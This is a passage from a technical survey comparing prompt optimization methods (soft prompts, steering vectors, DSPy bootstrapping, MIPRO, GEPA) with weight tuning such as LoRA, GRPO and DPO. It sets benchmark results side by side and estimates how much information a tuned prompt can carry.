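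In Hsu and Lai's construction, the prompt supplies all the information about the desired function. Each vector stores one sample of the function, and the attention layer averages the samples closest to the input. The prompt is in effect a lookup table, so high accuracy can require many vectors. For a function of eight variables with a bounded slope, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/5}$ with $n$ vectors, so halving it takes 32 times as many. These proofs establish that a suitable prompt exists, but not that training would find it, as *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out about the prefix constructions.

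Limiting the number of vectors also limits how much new material a transformer can memorize through a soft prompt. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

### Soft prompts against LoRA on newer models

The near parity on T5 has not held for all later models. Wang's group compared 32-vector prefixes with rank-64 adapters and full fine-tuning on three classification tasks, using one training example per class. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

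| Model | Task | Prefix | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | GoEmotions | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% |
| | DBpedia | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| | BigBench | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GoEmotions | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.8% |
| | DBpedia | 82.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| | BigBench | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.4% |

The table omits the untuned scores, so it gives only upper limits on the share of the gain that prefixes kept. On the Qwen model, those limits are 56% on GoEmotions, 87% on DBpedia and 77% on BigBench. Full fine-tuning is also an unreliable reference with so few examples, and on LLaMA2 it did much worse than LoRA on BigBench. Both models are smaller than the 11-billion-weight T5 model on which soft prompts caught up with full fine-tuning. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a well-trained prefix could do on a large model with plenty of data.

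Training settings can easily distort such comparisons. Lester and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.3 for soft prompts and 0.001 for full fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) trained both soft prompts and rank-8 adapters with GRPO on models that accept images, and used a learning rate a thousand times higher for the soft prompts. The soft prompts were still harder to train and evaluate than the adapters or the paper's own method, which trains an image to serve as the prompt. This was partly because the software running the models handled ready-made input vectors differently from one model to the next. So a developer may prefer an adapter even where a soft prompt could score as well.

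### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A steering vector avoids the competition for attention because the model adds it directly to its internal state. At each position in the text, a transformer carries a running vector, $h_\ell$, from layer to layer. Steering replaces it with

$$h_\ell+s_\ell,$$

where $s_\ell$ is the same for every position and every input. With one vector per layer, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained numbers.

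Researchers often calculate steering vectors by comparing a model's internal states on contrasting texts, such as positive and negative reviews. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to math problems. The table shows accuracy when training and test problems came from the same collection, and the share of the gain, calculated from the scores.

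| Test | Model | Untuned | Steering vectors | All weights | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
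| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

The vectors kept at least 80% of the gain in every case. Rank-4 adapters did better than the vectors on three of the four models and slightly worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 116% may be due to overfitting in full fine-tuning, as Sinii's group suggests, or to poor settings, since the group tried only a narrow range.

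The near-zero scores before tuning make the gains look more impressive than they are. The reward required a correct answer in a prescribed box, so some of the improvement must come from learning the format.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), tested harder mathematics, where the gains were larger. It averaged scores on six sets of competition and university-level problems. Training one vector per layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 14.3% to 42.9%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 43.8%, so the vectors achieved 97% of the gain from full fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors raised the average from 11.7% to 25.8% and full fine-tuning raised it to 26.4%, so the vectors achieved 96% of the gain.

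These baselines come from sampling each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The untuned Llama model scores 21.5% if it always picks the most probable token instead, and that is two-thirds of the way to the fully tuned score. Measured from this higher baseline, the vectors kept 88% of the gain on Llama and 95% on Qwen. Reinforcement learning evidently worked partly by teaching both models to choose less randomly.

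A single vector in one layer was often nearly as good. The best one raised the Qwen model to 40.1%, or 87% of the gain measured from the sampled baseline. The vectors also worked in some related models but not others. Those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the improvement it got from vectors trained on it directly, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

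The vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's last layer raised accuracy to 29.4%, about half of the full gain, mostly by making the model start its response with the word "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, the untuned model's accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. Specifying that token takes about 17 bits. On the Llama model, the corresponding word was "Step", and it helped less.

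## Choosing a few demonstrations and rewriting the instruction

Prompt optimizers search automatically for useful text, such as the "To" that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They need only the model's output, so they also work on closed models whose weights the developer can't change.

### Keeping the traces that worked

Developers usually have questions and correct final answers, but no examples of what the steps in between should produce. For the archive pipeline, nobody has written down what a good search query looks like. The *DSPy* compiler collects such examples by running the pipeline itself. This method, bootstrapping, works as follows:

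1. Run the pipeline on training cases and record the input and output of every module (a step that calls a language model).
2. Score each final answer. Keep the whole trace if the score is high enough, and discard it otherwise.
3. Add each step's input and output from the surviving traces to that module's pool of possible demonstrations.
4. Draw several sets of demonstrations from the pools, test each set on validation cases and keep the best one.

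A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that every step was good, so a poor search query can enter the pool if the pipeline reaches the right answer by luck. The method still worked well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When told to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 solved 50.0% of the development problems without demonstrations and 63.0% with eight random question-answer pairs. Bootstrapped demonstrations, which include the model's own reasoning, raised this to 80.3%, compared with 78.6% for demonstrations with human-written reasoning. On the test set, bootstrapped demonstrations scored 72.9% and those with human-written reasoning scored 72.4%.

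Demonstrations can also change how a model approaches a task. A simpler program, which asked GPT-3.5 for the answer alone, scored 24.0%. It scored 64.7% after two rounds of bootstrapping, with the program from the first round producing the demonstrations for the second. The winning demonstrations included reasoning in the space meant for the answer, and the model then wrote its own reasoning there too.

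### Searching combinations with a surrogate model

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) added instructions to the search. Its optimizer, MIPRO, first has a language model write candidate instructions for every module. The model's prompt includes a summary of the training data, a summary of the pipeline's code and some successful traces. Bootstrapping supplies candidate sets of demonstrations. MIPRO then picks one instruction and one demonstration set for each module.

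Even a small pipeline has too many combinations to test. One such pipeline answers HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Its two modules have two menus each, and with 30 items on each menu there are 810,000 combinations. The budget allowed the equivalent of 50 full passes over 500 training questions.

MIPRO fits about 300 trials into this budget by scoring each one on a small random batch. It chooses the combination of instructions and demonstrations for each trial by Bayesian optimization, using a surrogate model fitted to the scores so far. From time to time it takes the combination with the best average score and tests it on the whole training set, and at the end it returns the best of those it has fully tested. Each trial gives a single score for the whole pipeline, but over many trials the surrogate can also estimate which module's instruction raised or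 lowered that score.

### Rewriting instructions from failures

MIPRO learns only from scores during its search, and its menus stay fixed. GEPA also uses the text of the traces. A pipeline that fails leaves behind its queries, its reasoning and perhaps an error message from the grader, and a language model can often tell from these what went wrong. Each round of GEPA has four steps:

1. Pick one candidate (a complete set of prompts) from a pool, and pick one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
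2. Run the candidate on a few training cases, and record the traces, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Give this record and the module's current instruction to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new instruction.
4. Run the new version on the same cases. If its average score has improved, test it on a separate set of selection cases and add it to the pool.

The choice in step 1 matters because a candidate with a lower average may succeed where the best one fails. Suppose that one set of prompts for the archive pipeline answers 70% of questions but fails on those involving dates, while another answers only 60% but handles dates well. A search that always continued from the best average would ignore the second set and would have to find prompts that handle dates again. GEPA instead records which candidates score best on each selection case. It forms a Pareto set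 from the candidates that lead on at least one case, leaving out any that another candidate matches or beats on every case. GEPA draws from this set at random, favouring candidates that lead on more cases, and returns the candidate with the best average when the search ends.

### How many bits a prompt can hold

There are 3,921,225 ways to choose 4 demonstrations from 100, so about 22 bits are enough to specify the choice. The table compares this with other changes to a prompt, again assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

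| Change to the prompt | Bits |
|---|---|
| MIPRO's choice of one item from each of four menus of 30 | 20 |
| 4 of 100 demonstrations, in any order | 22 |
| 4 of 100 demonstrations, in a particular order | 26 |
| 10 of 10,000 demonstrations | 111 |
| 1,000 of 10,000 demonstrations | 4,700 |
| 500-token instruction in ordinary prose | 500 to 1,500 |
| 500-token instruction, any tokens allowed | 8,600 |

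The last figure is an upper limit, and any sensible instruction can be described in fewer bits. Almost all sequences of 500 tokens are gibberish, and a good code gives shorter descriptions to likelier text. If a language model serves as the code, a token to which it assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The range in the table assumes one to three bits per token. A cap in bits would then favour plain instructions over strange ones. For example, the remarks about honey and dolphins that sharply reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy would use more bits than ordinary advice of the same length.

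The bit counts for demonstrations are small only if the pool counts as part of the untuned system. That is reasonable if a developer fixed the pool beforehand, without looking at the cases used for tuning. Otherwise the demonstrations themselves count as tuned text, and four demonstrations of 200 tokens each could take up to 14,000 bits. The same applies to MIPRO's menus, because MIPRO draws its demonstrations from the training cases that it also uses for scoring. Its 20 bits therefore understate how much information from those cases can enter the prompt.

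Capping a prompt's length in tokens would favour different prompts than capping the number of bits needed to specify it. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's instructions were up to 9.2 times shorter than the prompts from MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO that also adds demonstrations. But picking long demonstrations from a fixed pool can take far fewer bits than writing a short instruction from scratch.

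### Demonstrations against instructions

In 2024, tuning demonstrations clearly worked better than tuning instructions. Opsahl-Ong's group optimized seven pipelines built on Llama-3-8B and averaged five runs of each method. The table gives test scores for MIPRO tuning only instructions, random search over bootstrapped demonstrations, and MIPRO tuning both. The study didn't tune weights, so the last two columns give shares of the gain from tuning instructions and demonstrations together.

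| Task | Untuned | Instructions | Demonstrations | Both | Share, instructions | Share, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic with negations) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 23% | 61% |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 7% | 94% |
| HoVer (finding evidence) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 | 57% | 87% |
| HotpotQA with format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 | 50% | 25% |
| Iris (classifying flowers) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 | −9% | 112% |
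| Iris, misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 | 67% | 73% |
| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 | −2% | 111% |

The median share is 87% for demonstrations and 23% for instructions. The exception is the version of HotpotQA with format rules, which required lower case for names of people, "Peace!" at the end of dates, no punctuation in place names, and capitals for everything else. A few examples may not show all of these rules, but an instruction can state them.

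Some of the largest gains probably have little to do with the task. Diagnosing heart disease is a yes-or-no question, so guessing should score about 50%, but the untuned pipeline scored 26.8%. It must have been making a systematic error, such as answering in a form the grader rejected. The heart disease result is therefore weak evidence for Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' inference that good demonstrations mainly convey how to reason and not just the format, although the inference may hold for the logic problems.

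*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun et al., 2024) reached a similar conclusion on more than 20 tasks with Google's PaLM 2. Pairing the instruction "Let's think step by step" with demonstrations found by random search worked better than pairing carefully optimized instructions with randomly chosen demonstrations. Optimizing both the instruction and the demonstrations worked best. The paper also found that instruction optimizers sometimes included examples in the instructions they wrote, and that these examples contributed more to performance than the rest of the text.

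GEPA reversed the ranking a year later. Agrawal's group compared optimizers on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, which averaged 53.0 before tuning. MIPROv2 raised the average by 4.1 points with instructions alone and by 5.6 with demonstrations as well, while GEPA raised it by 12.2 without demonstrations. On HotpotQA, MIPROv2's instructions left the score at its untuned 38.0, and adding demonstrations raised it to 58.0. GEPA reached 69.0 by rewriting instructions alone. The earlier advantage of demonstrations on this kind of task therefore came at least partly from poor instruction writing. On a privacy task, adding demonstrations lowered MIPROv2's score from 91.9 to 83.4.

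These results also allow a rough estimate of how much gain is lost when an optimizer can only choose from candidates written in advance. MIPROv2, which works this way, achieved 46% of GEPA's gain on GPT-4.1 Mini and 27% on Qwen3-8B. But much depends on the candidates. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B gave GPT-4.1 Mini a gain of 9.0 points without any changes, or 74% of what GEPA achieved by working on that model directly. A developer who already had those prompts could select them with a few bits, but only because an earlier search had produced them.

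### How many demonstrations are enough

Four demonstrations can show at most four different answers, so a tight cap on demonstrations should hurt when a task has dozens of possible answers. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested this on five short-text classification datasets with between 6 and 151 categories, using a version of Llama-2-7B that could read 80,000 tokens at once. Going from 10 to 1,000 randomly chosen demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average and by as much as 50.8. They also cite a parallel study of Gemini 1.5 by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who found that many demonstrations helped with both classification and text generation.

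Larger models needed fewer demonstrations. On the dataset with 151 categories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved beyond the usual handful of demonstrations but levelled off early. Part of the improvement came from learning which category names were valid, and a list in the instruction could probably provide that information more efficiently.

The model seems to use a long list of demonstrations mainly to look things up. When Bertsch's group restricted attention so that each demonstration could interact only with others in its block, blocks of 50 were enough to recover 95% of full performance on Banking-77, a set of bank customers' questions in 77 categories. If the model were working out a general rule from all the demonstrations together, this restriction should have lowered performance more.

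A search engine can do much of the same looking up before the model runs. On Banking-77, prompts with one demonstration selected for its similarity to the question scored 51.5 points higher than prompts with one chosen at random. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage fell to 4.9 points. Retrieval keeps each prompt short, but the tuned system includes the whole store of about 10,000 labelled questions, and a cap on demonstrations per prompt wouldn't limit the size of that store.

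The benefit of adding more demonstrations varies with the task. According to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024), classification improved steadily as the demonstrations grew to 64,000 tokens, while gains on summarization slowed and results on other tasks were mixed.

On reasoning tasks, a few well-chosen demonstrations can work as well as many. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, ranked demonstrations by their estimated effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best demonstrations did almost as well as all 42. On two other tasks, accuracy peaked with a small set of the best demonstrations and fell as more were added. On one of these, a task about geometric shapes, adding demonstrations at random had seemed to raise accuracy almost continuously, because a larger random sample was more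 likely to include the few useful ones.

Language models also need few demonstrations to judge the quality of text. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested them with up to fifteen, and in most cases the results changed little after three to five. On one of the five datasets, two Gemini models were still improving at fifteen. A cap of about five demonstrations therefore seems to lose little performance on grading and some reasoning tasks, but a lot on sorting text into many categories, especially with a small model.

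### Demonstrations for reasoning models

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer directly or after a short explanation. Current models can reason at length before answering, which gives them another way to work out what a task requires. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) measured how well models rank texts by reading difficulty. Going from no examples to one per difficulty level raised the rank correlation by 0.080 when models scored texts directly, but by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning.

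Even strong recent models gain a lot from demonstrations when reasoning is off or set to low. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track positions in a graph and answer with a single word. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, and Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also improved substantially.

On mathematics, demonstrations may be useless or harmful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that strong models did about as well on GSM8K and MATH without worked examples as with them, and often better. Better-written examples helped but rarely beat a prompt without any. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested Qwen3 models and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output on harder mathematics and science questions. Examples with long reasoning lowered their scores, despite being relevant to the problem.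 One possible reason is that demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, describes this effect, which led its developers to test those problems without demonstrations.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that more worked solutions can help reasoning models. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per problem. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.8% given the same 128 solutions. For models without a reasoning mode, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, accuracy was unstable and often fell as the number of solutions grew. Qwen3's gain is measured from 16 solutions rather than from none, so it is compatible with the finding that a few examples do harm.

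Chung's group found that order mattered more as they added solutions, whereas in classification it matters less as examples are added. On one maths task with 64 solutions, a better order improved accuracy by up to 5.4 points. Specifying an order for 64 items can take 296 bits, so limiting only the number of examples still leaves the optimizer a good deal of freedom.

Forbidding a few demonstrations would lower a reasoning model's score on hard mathematics little or not at all. An instruction optimizer such as GEPA is still useful there. Qwen3-8B scored 27.3% on the 2025 AIME competition problems before optimization, 32.0% with GEPA, and 20.0% with MIPROv2, which uses demonstrations.

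### A weak search or a low ceiling

When a prompt optimizer stops finding improvements, either no better prompt exists or the optimizer has failed to find one. Only the first would be a drawback of limiting tuning to the prompt. Comparing optimizers that can write any text helps to distinguish the two explanations, because these optimizers differ only in how they search.

In GEPA's experiments, the gain depended heavily on the search method. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points when it drew candidates from the Pareto set, 6.1 when it always continued from the candidate with the best average, and 5.1 when the search kept the best four candidates.

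GEPA also misses some of the possible gains. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed search procedure with ReASearch, a language model with tools for testing a prompt on training cases, checking its average score on validation cases and analysing the results in Python. The model decides what to test, when to return to an earlier prompt and when to recheck a promising score. It also keeps a file of lessons, and chooses the final prompt after reviewing the whole history instead of automatically taking the one with the top validation score.

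Both optimizers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write prompts and made the same number of calls to the model whose prompt they were tuning. The table gives average test scores over three runs.

| Task | Model | Untuned | GEPA | ReASearch | GEPA's share of ReASearch's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | GPT-4.1 mini | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 | 78% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1-8B | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 41% |
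| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 37% |

The clearest result is on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5 solved 50% more tasks after ReASearch rewrote its system prompt, while GEPA produced just over a third of that gain. On the other three benchmarks, the two methods differ by one to two points. Comparing GEPA with weight tuning therefore gives only a lower limit on what prompts can achieve.

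The gain from prompt tuning also depends on the starting prompt and pipeline. GPT-4.1 mini began at 63.0 on HotpotQA here, and GEPA added 2.8 points. In Agrawal's experiments, it began at 38.0 and GEPA added 31. The setups differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a large gain from prompt tuning can mean that the original system was poor.

A much smaller change to the search can also help. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) keeps GEPA's procedure but changes which failures go to the rewriting model. GEPA normally gives the model three training cases from a shuffled list. AdaGEPA replaces at most one with a case that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. For example, if a dialogue system often misreads what users want, the replacement case tests this.

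With the same number of rollouts, AdaGEPA finished 0.7 to 3.0 points ahead of GEPA on all six benchmarks in the main experiments. Targeting the replacement mattered, since on a dialogue task a random replacement did no better than leaving the three cases alone. Replacing all three cases gave a faster start on that task, but GEPA later caught up.

GEPA's test on three cases is a poor guide to whether a rewritten prompt is better. Chen and colleagues examined 458 rewritten prompts, from several versions of the search, that had all beaten their predecessors on this test. Only 233 of them (51%) also did so on the full validation set, and the correlation between the improvements on the two tests was 0.08. Much of the rollout budget therefore goes to testing changes that only seemed to help.

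Part of AdaGEPA's lead came from improving faster early on, and the lead shrank with more rollouts. In the first study of the dialogue task, in which a model must track what a user has asked for, AdaGEPA led by 4.0 points after 560 rollouts and 2.5 points after 1,120. Chen and colleagues then ran two more studies of the task, with 15 more pairs of runs. AdaGEPA led by 1.8 and 1.6 points at 560 rollouts, but at 1,120 it was 0.4 points behind in one study and level in the other. In these two studies, both optimizers' averages ended between 55.1% and 55.6%. That could be close to the best any prompt can do for that model, but the optimizers rewrite prompts in nearly the same way, so both may miss the same better prompts.

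## Prompts against weights on the same tasks

The score at which prompt optimizers level off doesn't show how much further the same model could go with tuned weights. Measuring that takes four scores on the same tasks: with nothing tuned ($U$), with tuned prompts ($P$), with tuned weights ($W$) and with both tuned ($B$). Tuning both gives the optimizer the most freedom, so the share of the gain that survives a prompt-only cap is

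$$\frac{P-U}{B-U}.$$

The rest of the gain is what tuned weights add once the prompts are good.

Three studies each supply some of these scores. Agrawal and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on six tasks, once by rewriting its prompts with GEPA and once by training its weights with GRPO. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares prompt optimizers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. *P^2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines GEPA and GRPO in a single training run but gives no score for tuned prompts alone.

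In the table, "Prompts" always means GEPA. Because $P$ and $B$ are never available together, the last column divides the gain from prompts by the gain from weights, $(P-U)/(W-U)$. It has a dash where a score is missing or where weight training lowered the score.

| Study | Model and task | Untuned | Prompts | Weights | Both | Prompts' gain relative to weights' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 42.3 | 62.3 | 43.3 | – | 2,000% |
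| | IFBench (exact instructions) | 36.9 | 38.6 | 35.9 | – | – |
| | HoVer (finding evidence) | 35.3 | 52.3 | 38.7 | – | 509% |
| | PUPA (protecting privacy) | 80.8 | 91.9 | 86.7 | – | 189% |
| | AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 38.0 | – | 44% |
| | LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 52.0 | 51.3 | – | 127% |
| | Average of the six | 45.2 | 54.9 | 48.9 | – | 261% |
| Zhou and Cheng | Llama-3.1-8B, average of five tasks | 19.4 | 21.3 | 21.0 | – | 118% |
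| | Qwen3.5-9B, average of five tasks | 41.4 | 43.0 | 40.0 | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, average of six maths tests | 45.9 | – | 54.9 | 63.0 | – |
| | Qwen3-8B, average of six maths tests | 47.0 | – | 59.2 | 64.0 | – |

A share of 2,000% indicates that the weight training achieved very little. The first two studies are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that optimizing only prompts produces larger gains than training weights.

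### GEPA against GRPO

The GEPA paper's main result is that GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO's 24,000. These percentages are percentage points. The largest lead in the results is 19 points, on HotpotQA, and the conference version of the abstract gives 19 instead of 20.

The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That prompt improved the score by only 1.7 points. GEPA's complete searches took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, on average about a sixth as many as GRPO used. GEPA used most of them for validation, which selects among candidate prompts but provides no feedback for writing better ones.

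The counts for GRPO and GEPA don't cover the same work. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts cover 500 training steps of 48 attempts each and exclude validation. Checking 300 validation cases every 20 steps, at one attempt per case, would add about 7,500. GEPA's count includes validation but leaves out calls to the model that rewrites the instructions. After either correction, GEPA still needed far fewer attempts at the task.

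GEPA achieved only 44% of GRPO's gain on AIME 2025. The model attempted each of the test's 30 problems five times. Of these 150 attempts, 41 were correct before tuning, 48 with GEPA's prompt and 57 after GRPO. A nine-attempt difference on 30 problems is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with other results on competition mathematics.

### How good was the weight training?

In these six-task runs, GRPO trained only a rank-16 adapter. Both methods were therefore limited in capacity, so the experiment can't measure how much performance is lost by tuning only prompts instead of tuning without restrictions.

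The adapter's size probably didn't limit GRPO. At one bit per rollout, the rewards supply at most 24,000 bits, far fewer than a rank-16 adapter can store. Agrawal's group also ran GRPO on all the weights, using a simpler version of HoVer with two searches, and GEPA had a similar lead in the learning curves.

A more likely handicap is the small amount of training. HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer had 150 training questions each, and AIME had 45. Thinking Machines Lab's run on MATH made more than thirteen times as many attempts. The adapter runs also reportedly accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these were training steps, the whole run made only 25 updates. The learning rate looks reasonable, since it was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning and the group tried several values by hand.

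Longer training can improve Qwen3-8B much more, at least in mathematics. Lu and colleagues trained it with GRPO for ten passes over 5,000 problems, with six attempts per problem in each pass, for a total of 300,000 attempts. Its average score on six maths tests rose by 12.2 points. In the GEPA study, GRPO raised its average score by 3.7 points, though on a different mix of tasks.

The DPO runs were even smaller. Zhou and Cheng took at most 150 training questions, sampled four answers to each, and trained a rank-16 adapter on them for two passes at one fixed learning rate. This lowered Qwen3.5-9B's average score. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose entirely because of HotpotQA, where DPO raised the score from 32.3 to 41.0. GEPA also reached 41.0 there. On the other four tasks, DPO changed Llama's score by at most one point. Zhou and Cheng note that they compared final scores without matching the methods'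 costs.

These experiments still show that a developer with 150 labelled cases and a modest budget would have lost little by tuning only prompts, and would often have ended up with a better system. That situation is common, and the archive pipeline might well be in it. The experiments are much less informative about a developer with thousands of cases and enough money for a long training run.

### Three possible reasons for a difference

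Wahi lists three things that could make one method beat another: the behaviours it can express, how efficiently its optimizer finds them, and how much information the feedback contains. If tuning were limited to prompts, only the first would be a lasting disadvantage, because better search or richer feedback could remove the other two without loosening that limit.

GRPO's poor result on HotpotQA is unlikely to come from a limit on what changes to the weights can express. Developers can train a model to behave without a prompt as it previously did with one, so a change to the weights could probably have produced much of GEPA's 20-point gain. Wahi points out that a search through a larger set of possible systems can miss what a more structured search of a smaller set finds quickly, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

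The difference in feedback is a better explanation. After each attempt at HotpotQA or HoVer, GEPA received a list of the documents the pipeline still had to find at each stage, while GRPO received a score. Identifying one missing article among a million takes about 20 bits, and a right-or-wrong score carries at most one. The list also shows which step failed, which GRPO has to infer from many attempts.

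The pattern across tasks partly supports this. In PUPA, a trusted model gets help from an untrusted one without revealing personal details. The feedback scored answer quality and leaked information separately, and GEPA led by 5.2 points. The descriptions of the two maths tasks mention no itemized feedback, and GEPA led by 0.7 points on one and trailed on the other. IFBench fits less well. Its feedback named every instruction the model had broken, but GEPA gained only 1.7 points, perhaps because the test used kinds of instruction absent from the training cases.

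MIPROv2 is a partial control for written feedback. Its search uses only scores, but it also draws on successful traces when it drafts instructions. It raised Qwen3-8B's average by 2.6 points, or 71% of GRPO's gain, using at most 6,926 rollouts per task, while GEPA raised it by 9.6 points. So without written feedback, prompt tuning fell somewhat behind weight tuning on average. But MIPROv2 beat GRPO by 12.0 points on HotpotQA and 8.7 on HoVer, so written feedback can't be the whole reason for GEPA's lead over GRPO on these two tasks.

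Detailed feedback may also help when the judges are unreliable. According to *Lineage Is Memory* (2026), Lumer and colleagues found that, with noisy judges, scoring each aspect of an answer separately led to prompts that transferred better than those from a single overall score.

### How much depends on the prompt search

In *ESPO* (2026), several optimizers started from the same poor prompt, which averaged 31.1% over seven datasets. MIPROv2 raised the average to 44.0%, while ESPO, which groups a prompt's errors before rewriting it, reached 74.7%. Trying only MIPROv2 would have missed 70% of a gain that was possible without changing the weights.

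GEPA can fail when it has too few rollouts. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250 returned the starting prompt unchanged. With a budget of 1,000, only 5% did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

Zhou and Cheng improved on GEPA by postponing the full validation tests. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts, screening each on three training questions, and then fully validates only 20. A small neural network helps choose the 20 by predicting scores and favouring prompts unlike those already tested. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average score rose by 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 for GEPA. Choosing the 20 at random worked nearly as well, with a gain of 3.8 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the larger pool.

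A more elaborate search isn't always better, however. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) kept a single prompt, with no candidate pool or Pareto set, and had a teacher model revise it repeatedly after reading the results of new rollouts. This matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. Some of GEPA's machinery may therefore compensate for a weak rewriting model, in which case prompt tuning should need fewer rollouts as models improve. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) likewise found that none of three increasingly sophisticated search strategies was best across three benchmarks.

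Chang and Chen also tested interactive games, where their method performed about as well as GEPA. GRPO did better than prompt tuning on some tasks, which they describe as less amenable to prompt optimization. This is evidence that tuning only the prompt can reduce the gains outside mathematics too. It doesn't establish whether no good enough prompt exists or whether one was just hard to find.

Task type does not reliably predict which method will win. *Lineage Is Memory* cites experiments by Giummarra and colleagues in which GEPA, used with locally run reasoning models, improved accuracy on MATH-500 but not on HotpotQA. This is nearly the reverse of the results in the GEPA paper, where HotpotQA showed the largest gain.

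### Why the search stalls on mixed reasoning problems

In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why prompt optimization works on some tasks and fails on others. They froze a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and trained a copy of it to write system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every question. They rewarded the copy based on how accurately the frozen model answered with each prompt. Accuracy rose steadily with 64 training questions for IFBench but stayed flat with the 30 problems from AIME 2024. GEPA also improved the score on IFBench but not on AIME.

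An optimizer can choose the better of two prompts only if the real difference between them stands out from luck. Suppose it tries $N$ prompts on one problem, makes $M$ attempts with each, and prompt $n$ succeeds with probability $p_n$. Let $s^2$ be the variance of these probabilities across the prompts, and let $v$ be the average of $p_n(1-p_n)$. Gao and colleagues show that the expected variance of the measured scores is

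$$\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\frac{v}{M}+s^2.$$

The first term comes from luck and shrinks with more attempts. The second comes from real differences between the prompts.

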